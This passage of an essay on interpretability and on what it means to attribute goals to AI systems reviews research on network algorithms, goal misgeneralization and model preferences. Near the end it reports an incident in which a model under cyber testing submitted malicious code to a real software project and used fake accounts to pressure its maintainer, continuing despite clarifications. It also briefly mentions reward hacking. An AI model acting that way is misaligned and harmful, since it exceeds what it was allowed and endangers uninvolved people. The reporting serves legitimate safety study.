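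McCracken and colleagues found evidence for this in clock networks, pizza networks and networks with no attention. In all three, a typical first-layer neuron responds to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Replacing the neurons' responses with fitted waves often left the networks just as accurate. The algorithm is an abstract template, and McCracken and colleagues allow that the clock and the pizza may be different ways of implementing it.

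Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that the networks differ in this way. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, and examined all the neurons belonging to one circle together. In both networks, the activity in the first layer after attention formed the flat disc expected from the pizza procedure rather than the ring expected from the clock procedure. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

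This is strong evidence against the original account of the clock network, especially since some of it comes from the same trained networks. But the two 2025 papers share several researchers, so neither independently confirms the other. The original networks also differed greatly in distance irrelevance, and a shared shape in one layer doesn't explain why. The networks probably use the same algorithm at a coarse level of description but differ at a more detailed one, which is the kind of case McClamrock had in mind.

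The first study had also compared the networks mainly with two candidate procedures, using measures that could distinguish between those two procedures. Even though the researchers could look inside the networks, they still had to think of the right candidate.

### How Claude adds

Large language models are much harder to analyze than these small networks. In the method Anthropic (2025) describes, researchers first identify *features*, interpretable building blocks of the model's computation, and then trace *circuits*, the processes by which features interact to produce an answer.

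Anthropic's researchers used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found two routes that work in parallel. One estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they determine the answer. If the first route narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for instance, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

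When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. The method it described correctly adds 36 and 59, so someone who saw only the answer and the description would have had no reason to doubt that Claude had used that method.

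Anderson valued records of people thinking aloud, but the timing of such a record matters. In this case, Claude gave its explanation after it had answered. A model that writes out the steps first can use them to reach the answer, although it may still work out part of the answer in other ways.

Errors might have revealed the difference, because a mistake in the estimate could make the answer wrong by exactly ten. A single mistake of this kind would be ambiguous, since someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 also gets 85. But a bad estimate could also make a total too high or affect a sum with no carry, such as 31 + 52, and forgetting to carry can do neither. An observer who saw enough errors could therefore distinguish the two methods, but only after thinking of the parallel routes. Looking inside helped mainly by suggesting an algorithm few people would have guessed.

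### Many explanations of one network

Even a complete description of a network may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for a good explanation single out one algorithm. They used networks small enough to let them check an enormous number of possibilities.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking whether only the first is true or only the second is.

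The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be running. Both passed the interchange test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations. These explanations conflicted over which operations the network performs or where it performs them.

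The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement leveled off after four functions.

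The researchers knew every weight in these networks, so they could compute the effect of any intervention. They were still uncertain about which simpler algorithm, if any, gives the right description. Some of this uncertainty came from lenient standards. For example, a circuit that can do the task alone may not be what the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to also account for the parts they leave out. Preferring the simplest explanation would help less, because in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

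The problem also occurs outside logic puzzles. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. But that network was tiny next to a language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. Researchers who only want to predict or control a model may also accept any explanation that lets them do so. The ambiguity matters more if they want to know which steps the model actually takes.

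### When the mapping does the work

To claim that a network runs an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states. If interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, so this standard can't distinguish between those algorithms.

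The main assumptions are that different inputs leave the network in different internal states, and that for each possible answer there is some internal state that can produce it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then assign the label "carry a 1" to the state that 47 + 38 produces, whatever the network is doing. When the researcher changes the carry in the algorithm, the mapping can translate the change into a network state that happens to produce the predicted answer. The mapping has much the same freedom as Anderson's re-encoding of mental states.

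Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. In their task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found an apple, and Bob gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for the task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task.

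One remedy is to allow only *linear* mappings, which combine activations by weighted sums and can't match every network to every algorithm. But a researcher who uses them has to assume that the network stores information linearly, and will miss anything it stores differently.

That assumption is in some doubt. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single set of numbers to add to a language model's activations. Adding it at four different strengths steered the model toward four different tasks. If it had stood for one concept, a greater strength should have produced more of the same effect. The result shows that an intervention can produce a behavior without revealing what the altered activations ordinarily represent. It doesn't show that models normally store concepts this way, because Hewitt searched for a case like this. Hewitt also accepts that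 much of models' structure is linear.

More encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, a simpler mapping was enough for a perfect match. A researcher could therefore test whether an algorithm fits a trained network with a much simpler mapping than it needs to fit an untrained one. If so, that would be reasonable evidence that the network had learned something like the algorithm, although there is no agreed rule for how complex the mapping can be.

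### Are neurons the right units?

Researchers would also have less freedom in choosing a mapping if they knew which parts of a network to map onto. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which are additional networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a larger number of features. An explanation based on these features depends on how well the autoencoder captures the original network.

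In 2026, several groups argued for studying neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that explanations based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

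Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This is a problem because almost any two things have something in common. A stricter test is whether a description of a neuron lets someone predict its activity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

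They also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% increased prediction error by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, needs about twenty times as many for each piece of text as the smallest. An explanation that lists every important neuron will therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

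*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports Anthropic research on what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which explains a pairing that looks arbitrary from the inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

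They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. Removing neurons one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, would therefore often show no effect even when a neuron contributes to the answer.

These findings make neurons a more promising place to start, but more than one algorithm may still describe a network whose neurons are understandable. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues matched each logical operation to a single neuron and still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit. Every transistor in the 6502 is a simple switch, but it takes an engineer years to learn how thousands of them work together.

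## Which level a claim about an AI system's goals belongs to

It is fairly clear what researchers mean when they say that a network adds by placing numbers around a circle, even if the claim is hard to check. It is less clear what they mean when they say that an AI system has a goal. Imagine an *agent*, here a neural network that controls a character in a video game. The character has to get past pits and monsters, and there is a coin at the far right end of every level. During training, engineers gave the agent a reward of 1 whenever the character touched the coin, and adjusted the network so that it earned more reward. The finished agent reaches the coin every time. Someone who says that its goal is to get the coin could mean any of four things:

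- Training adjusted the agent to touch the coin more often. This is a claim about its *training objective*.
- The agent's behavior comes out as roughly rational if we assume that it wants the coin. This is a claim about an *attributed goal*.
- The agent has an internal state that encodes getting the coin and causes it to select actions that lead there. This is a claim about a *represented goal*.
- Particular units and weights in the network carry that state.

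Some of these claims can be true of a system while others are false. An agent at the start of training, which jumps straight into the first pit, already has a training objective, but none of the other claims is true of it. If a programmer wrote a few rules that steered the character to the coin, the program would have an attributed goal without any training. An agent could also, in principle, work from an enormous table with a move for every possible screen. It would behave as if it wanted the coin, but it would have no state that represented getting it.

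### Where the claims fall on Marr's levels

A training objective fits better at the level for learning that Poggio added above Marr's three levels than at Marr's computational level, because it is a fact about how engineers changed the network. The objective does specify a problem and a measure of success, but the computational level describes the function that the system itself computes and why that function suits its task. The beginner that jumps into the pit and the finished agent compute very different functions, although their training objective is the same.

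There are two systems to describe, the learning system and the trained agent, and it is easy to mix them up. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximize reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, a rule for updating estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The implementation level includes the design of the network. This describes the learning system well, but after training, engineers can switch off the learning rule and the agent will play just as well. The agent's own algorithm is whatever the finished network does to turn a picture of the screen into a move. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that researchers can apply the levels again to a part of a system, and researchers can also apply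 them to a trained agent.

An attributed goal fits better at the computational level, or at Newell's knowledge level, which leaves out representations. The fit is imperfect because Marr's "why" came from the task and the environment, whereas an observer can attribute a goal that serves no purpose. If a faulty game-playing agent kept navigating to the nearest wall and running into it, hitting walls might be the best goal to attribute, but nothing about the game would explain why an agent should do that.

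A represented goal belongs to the algorithmic level, but it isn't a full algorithm because it doesn't specify how the agent finds its route. It is therefore closer to Peacocke's level 1.5. What a state represents may also depend on facts outside the agent. A state that becomes active whenever the coin is on the screen might represent coins, round yellow things or the end of the game level. On some theories, which of these it represents depends on what usually causes the state or what function it has. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several such theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

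The units and weights are at the implementation level, but the boundary with the level above is not sharp in neural networks. A researcher who finds that a pattern across 200 units encodes the coin's position has described both a representation and its location.

### The training objective as a starting point

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Alexander Ku and colleagues choose to put the training objective at the computational level because people wrote it down, whereas much else about a language model is obscure. Researchers can therefore start from the objective and work out how the model is likely to behave. Ku and colleagues compare this approach with understanding birds through aerodynamics, which constrains every bird that flies.

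The recommended approach at the computational level is to ask what the objective favors and to compare the model with an ideal reasoner. At the algorithmic level, researchers would analyze the model's systematic errors, its judgments of similarity and its associations between words. At the implementation level, they would record from artificial neurons and alter them.

Language models are mainly trained to predict the next token. A system trained this way should do better when the right answer is common text, even if how common it is has nothing to do with the question. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

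This is good evidence that the objective helps predict behavior, but not that GPT-4 has the goal of predicting text. A native French speaker makes typical mistakes in English without having any goal of speaking French, and GPT-4's mistakes may likewise be traces of its earlier training.

Comparing a model with an ideal reasoner comes closer to asking about an attributed goal. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite do not reliably add up to one. The more often a model's probabilities fail to add up, the harder it is to find a single set of beliefs and goals that makes all of its choices rational.

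### Why the objective is not the goal

A training objective is still evidence about a goal, because training tends to eliminate agents whose goals lead to low reward. An agent that skillfully avoided coins would have received no reward. But the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent whose goal was to reach the right end would have received the same reward as one whose goal was to get the coin. A perfect training record is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other.

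A few exceptions in the training levels might not have been enough to change this. If the coin had been somewhere else in one level out of a hundred, an agent that always headed for the right end would still have earned about 99% of the possible reward, so training would have put little pressure on it to change.

The agent's goal could also be the reward itself. If touching the coin always produces reward, an agent that wants reward will go to the coin wherever the engineers put it. To distinguish these two goals, the engineers would need a situation in which the agent could get either the coin or the reward without the other, and could tell which was which.

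A forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that a system that hits a difficult target must look from the outside as if it wants something, though not necessarily that target. It gives the example of people, who want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Natural selection favored these desires because those who had them tended to leave more descendants, yet few people eat dinner for the sake of their descendants. The objective may also reveal little about how a system meets it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about next-token prediction, which can produce surprisingly sophisticated mechanisms.

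Language models have no single objective. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) describes three typical phases of training. A model learns first to predict text from the internet, then to predict examples of good dialogue, and finally to produce whole responses that people or other models rate highly. Anthropic notes that developers begin by training a system to predict text, even though such a system isn't what they ultimately want.

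Suppose the coin agent had first learned to copy human players, who often stopped to pick up fruit, and a later training phase rewarded only the coin. If picking up fruit didn't reduce that reward, nothing in the later phase would have discouraged the habit, and the finished agent might collect both. Neither objective alone would then describe its behavior. Nor would their sum, because the behavior also depends on the order and length of the phases.

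### The view that attribution is enough

Some philosophers, known as *interpretationists*, think that having a goal is just behaving in a way that makes the goal worth attributing. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as saying that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied a similar view to ChatGPT. On their definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

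"Well enough" needs a standard, and Berger and Dung report that Goldstein and Lederman look for the best combination of accuracy, precision and tractability. For the coin agent, a complete simulation of the network would be the most accurate and precise theory, but nobody could use it to work out a move by hand. "It wants something" is easy to use and never wrong, but it doesn't predict any particular move. "It wants the coin" does reasonably well on all three, since anyone who can see the game level can work out roughly where the character will go.

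The best argument for interpretationism is that other sciences also accept things as real because their best theories need them. Goldstein compares beliefs and desires to tectonic plates in geology. If psychology's job is to explain behavior, and the best explanation mentions a desire for the coin, then that desire is as real as the plates. We also attribute goals to each other without looking inside anyone's head. If a friend crosses town to meet us at a restaurant, we wouldn't decide that she never wanted to come because a brain scan found no state that stood for the restaurant. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism doesn't require a particular internal state for each belief or intention.

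A goal can also connect actions that otherwise seem unrelated. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little would connect the character's many conversations during the day or explain why a party gradually took shape.

Even when attributing a goal to a system predicts its behavior, the prediction may not show whose goal it is. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that everyday psychology predicts language models well, but treats their personas as fictional characters that the models generate. A theatergoer can predict what Hamlet will do from what Hamlet wants, although the actor doesn't want to kill anyone. Interpretationists can reasonably reply that the goal belongs to something smaller than the model. Goldstein suggests that each conversation is a separate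 agent with its own beliefs and desires.

### The view that a goal must be represented

Representationalism, the rival view, holds that a goal is something inside the system. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the view as requiring a state that carries information, can help cause behavior, and has content. For a goal, this content is an outcome that may or may not come about.

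The best argument for this view is that goals are supposed to explain behavior. When we say that the agent jumped over a pit because it wanted the coin, we seem to be naming a cause. But if wanting the coin only means behaving as though it wants the coin, the explanation comes close to saying that the agent went for the coin because it tends to go for coins. A represented goal could be a real cause, because changing it would change what the agent did. It would also give us a reason to expect sensible behavior in a game level nobody has tried.

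Interpretationists can reply that they care about everything an agent would do, including what it would do in untried game levels. An agent whose table of moves left out some screens would play badly on them, and the assumption that it wants the coin would predict its moves there badly. The two views therefore disagree most sharply about an agent with a complete table, which would always make the right move without representing any goal. No such table could exist for a realistic game, because even a screen of 20 by 20 black or white dots can show more than 10^120 pictures.

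A real agent must therefore use a more compact method, but that method need not include a state that represents the agent's goal. Both camps have reason to look for such a state. Representationalists would count it as the goal, and interpretationists could use it as evidence of how the agent would behave in situations that no one can test. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have desires. Researchers who don't want to take sides can use David Chalmers's term *quasi-desire*, which Berger and Dung adopt for any state that satisfies the interpretationist's definition, whether or not it is a real desire.

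### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

Attributing a goal to an agent requires assuming something about how well the agent pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about an agent's goal without assuming anything about its rationality.

They made the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's entire *policy*, π, which is the action it takes in every possible situation. All that remains is to split the policy into two parts. One is a reward function, *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The other is a *planner*, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's intelligence and all of its biases. A pair fits the agent if

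*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy π, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

Other pairs fit even though their planners do respond to reward. For any planner *p*, define a reversed planner, −*p*, that treats every reward function the way *p* would treat its opposite:

(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).

If *p* always chooses the best policy, −*p* always chooses the worst. Now give the reversed planner the opposite reward. The two minus signs cancel:

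(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose that the coin agent reaches a fork where one path leads to the coin and the other to a pit. At least three accounts predict that it will take the path to the coin:

| Account | Reward for coin | Reward for pit | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin and plans perfectly | 1 | 0 | Highest reward |
| It hates the coin and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward |
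| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Fixed habit |

Khan and Lund were both rational, and they made the same choices because the differences in their beliefs and stakes cancelled out. Here, a difference in goals cancels out a difference in rationality, which is a more serious problem than other ambiguities about reward. We don't need to know the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent prefers. If we knew that the agent planned perfectly, we could settle most other questions by watching it in enough environments. But the agent that wants the coin and the agent that hates the coin and perversely seeks what it hates behave identically in every environment.

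The difference would matter to anyone who built a machine to help the agent, since a machine that believed the agent hated coins would hide them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

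### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify dismissing the coin-hating agent as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer who has written the perfect planner and its reward only has to add two minus signs to get the perverse planner and the opposite reward, so the two programs are almost equally long.

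Some other absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines of code can describe an agent that wants nothing and follows the policy regardless, or one that plans perfectly but wants only to make exactly the moves it makes.

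The coin agent never makes a mistake, so "it wants the coin and plans perfectly" may be about as short as any other description of its policy, and simplicity gives little reason to prefer one. For agents that do make mistakes, such as people, Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate the bias from the preference in every price.

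They offer this last step as a conjecture. The whole argument also requires a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right pair could be written as a single character.

### Assumptions and data that narrow the choice

People routinely attribute goals to one another and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

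Engineers often assume noisy rationality, meaning that the agent usually chooses the better action but sometimes slips. In a simple version, the probability of choosing an action with reward *r* is proportional to *e*^(*βr*), where *β* measures how reliable the agent is. An agent that wants the coin and has *β* = 2 takes the path to it about 88% of the time, and so does an agent that hates the coin and has *β* = −2. Requiring *β* to be positive rules out the second agent, but we can't derive that requirement from the agent's behavior. Noisy rationality is also too strong an assumption for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. If someone always takes a longer road out of habit, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the person enjoys the longer road.

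Goldstein and Lederman's definition rests on a similar assumption. It attributes only the beliefs and desires that would make the system rational, so they don't need to rule out a perverse coin hater. An agent that wants to make exactly the moves it makes is harder to exclude, because it is perfectly rational. That interpretation fails because a real observer has seen only some of the levels, and a list of the moves the agent wanted to make there can't be used to predict its moves on the others. Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer the complete policy, so there was nothing left to predict.

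More data can help when combined with an assumption. Suppose the agent also accepts instructions, and an experimenter tells it to fetch a gem. If it does, this suggests that its planner isn't reversed, and the experimenter can then interpret its behavior in other levels. But the experimenter has to assume that the agent adopted the instructed goal and that it plans the same way without instructions. Similarly, if the agent tells us that it wants the coin, we learn something only if we assume that it describes its goals honestly and accurately.

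Examining the network can eliminate some pairs. If altering a state that encodes the target changes where the agent goes, the agent isn't following one fixed policy regardless of its reward. But this may not settle whether the agent loves or hates coins. Suppose the network calculates a number for each move, and the agent makes the move with the highest one. We could call that number a reward, or call it a penalty and say the agent seeks penalties. As with Anderson's re-encoding, only the description changes. Most of us would call the number a reward, because we assume a reward is whatever an agent acts to get.

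### Evidence for each kind of claim

Evidence about a training objective comes from the code that calculated the reward, the training data and the order of the training phases. The engineers' description isn't enough, because they may have rewarded something they didn't intend to. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. Its behavior gave the engineers a reason to check what they had rewarded, but only the code could confirm what that was.

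The best evidence for an attributed goal is behavior in situations where rival goals predict different actions. An experimenter could put the coin in the middle of a level, block the usual route, or place a gem at the right end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which tried a related test on GPT-4, proposes guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. If the character starts a level with the coin already in hand and still runs to the right end, the agent's goal may have been to reach the end, or it may just have a habit of running right. The experimenter should therefore include that habit among the rival explanations and write down what each predicts before running the test.

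A represented goal is easy to confuse with a represented fact. If researchers alter the state that encodes the coin's position and the agent runs to the new position, they have shown that it uses a map, but not that it represents getting the coin as its goal. Better evidence of a represented goal would be a state that they could change from "coin" to "gem" to make the agent head for the gem in any level, by whatever route was open. Behavior alone can provide weaker evidence. An agent that fetches whatever it is told to fetch, even in unfamiliar levels, probably has some state that encodes its current target. An agent that has only pursued coins may have no such state, because a target that never changes can be built into its weights.

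Friedman and Duede doubt that evidence from inside a system is enough on its own. They argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, and that telling the two apart requires watching how the system behaves as the circumstances and stakes change. The same seems true of goals. A state that directs the agent to the coin in ten similar game levels might be a lasting goal or a temporary step toward something else, and researchers would need to vary the levels to find out.

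A claim that particular units and weights carry a goal requires all the evidence that the goal is represented, plus evidence that those parts carry it. Altering them should redirect the agent, while altering other parts to the same extent should not. Researchers should also check whether a different set of units would pass the same tests, since Méloux and colleagues found many circuits for XOR that did. Even a well-supported claim may hold for only one network, because retraining the agent from a different random start might produce the same goal in different units.

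## What experiments have shown about the goals of trained models

Most experiments on the goals of trained models concern training objectives or attributed goals, because few people outside the developers can look inside the leading models. The letter-counting test, for example, started from the training objective. McCoy and colleagues report that test in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), where they also asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

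Bayes' rule explains why probable answers have an advantage. Suppose the correct answer is an odd sequence of words, and a model's imperfect decoding favors it over an ordinary sentence by 4 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text, the combined odds are 25 to 1 in its favor, and the model gets the answer wrong. A system that decoded perfectly would give the ordinary sentence no support, so its prior would make no difference.

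In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had been trained further to work through problems in writing before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. The later training had reduced the effect of the earlier objective but not removed it. Models have improved greatly since o1, and one that checks every letter in writing might show the effect only in the length of its reasoning.

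### Moving the coin

The agent that runs for a coin is based on a real experiment, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles on the way, so they had not simply lost their skill in an unfamiliar setting.

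In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so every key could be used to earn a reward. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

These results are strong evidence that the agents did not have the goal of getting the coin, or of opening chests and nothing else. They are weaker evidence of what the agents' goals were, since a habit of running right would produce the same behavior. The failure became much rarer when a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place, so training was more sensitive to exceptions than the small amount of reward involved would suggest.

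### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

With a language model, researchers can simply ask for thousands of choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

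*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models made choices that fitted this formula better and were less often circular, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they get larger, including some disturbing ones. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others.

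In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that results like this depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The original test forced a choice between two options. When GPT-4o could also answer that it had no preference, much of the apparent inequality between countries disappeared. This objection is strong against the particular rankings, because even a person forced to choose between two lives may fall back on some trivial difference. It is weaker against the finding that larger models are more consistent, because a bias in the question would not by itself produce that pattern.

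A model can also look more consistent when it reasons first. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes a study of choices between gambles. Models that reasoned in writing almost always chose the gamble with the higher expected value, but without such reasoning their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities. A utility function fitted to one set of choices would predict the other poorly.

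Even perfectly consistent preferences would be modest evidence of a goal. The prices in a shop's catalog rank its items consistently, but a catalog has no goals. A model that has learned which outcomes people usually prefer could likewise rank outcomes consistently without having goals of its own. A better test is whether the model acts on its reported preferences while working on a task.

### Telling a model that its target is real

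In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on whether four models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do the work. Three months later, the institute came across much worse conduct while testing something else.

UK AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts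 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Its behavior therefore had two possible explanations, which differ in the same way as the doctors Khan and Lund. The model might have believed there was nobody to harm, or it might have given little weight to harming people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing what the model knew.

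Their method relied on *compaction*. When a task gets too long for a model's context window, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program, which had no internet access, made up realistic responses to its actions. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

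After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. Only adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack made a large difference, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The contrast between the clarifications and the instruction fits better with a model that aims to complete its task than with one that aims to cause harm. If the model had been aiming to cause harm, a line in its own notes would probably not have stopped it so often. It seems to mostly respect an explicit prohibition but give little weight to harm that nobody has specifically ruled out. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the model was probably trying to complete the assigned task, though they say its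 motivation is hard to analyze.

### When beliefs depend on goals

The replays would settle the matter if the model had accepted what it was told. Telling Khan and Lund that the two infections are equally common reveals the difference between them only because both doctors then act on the new figure. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked directly, but it may have relied on a different belief while it worked. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, the researchers also asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no evidence for this.

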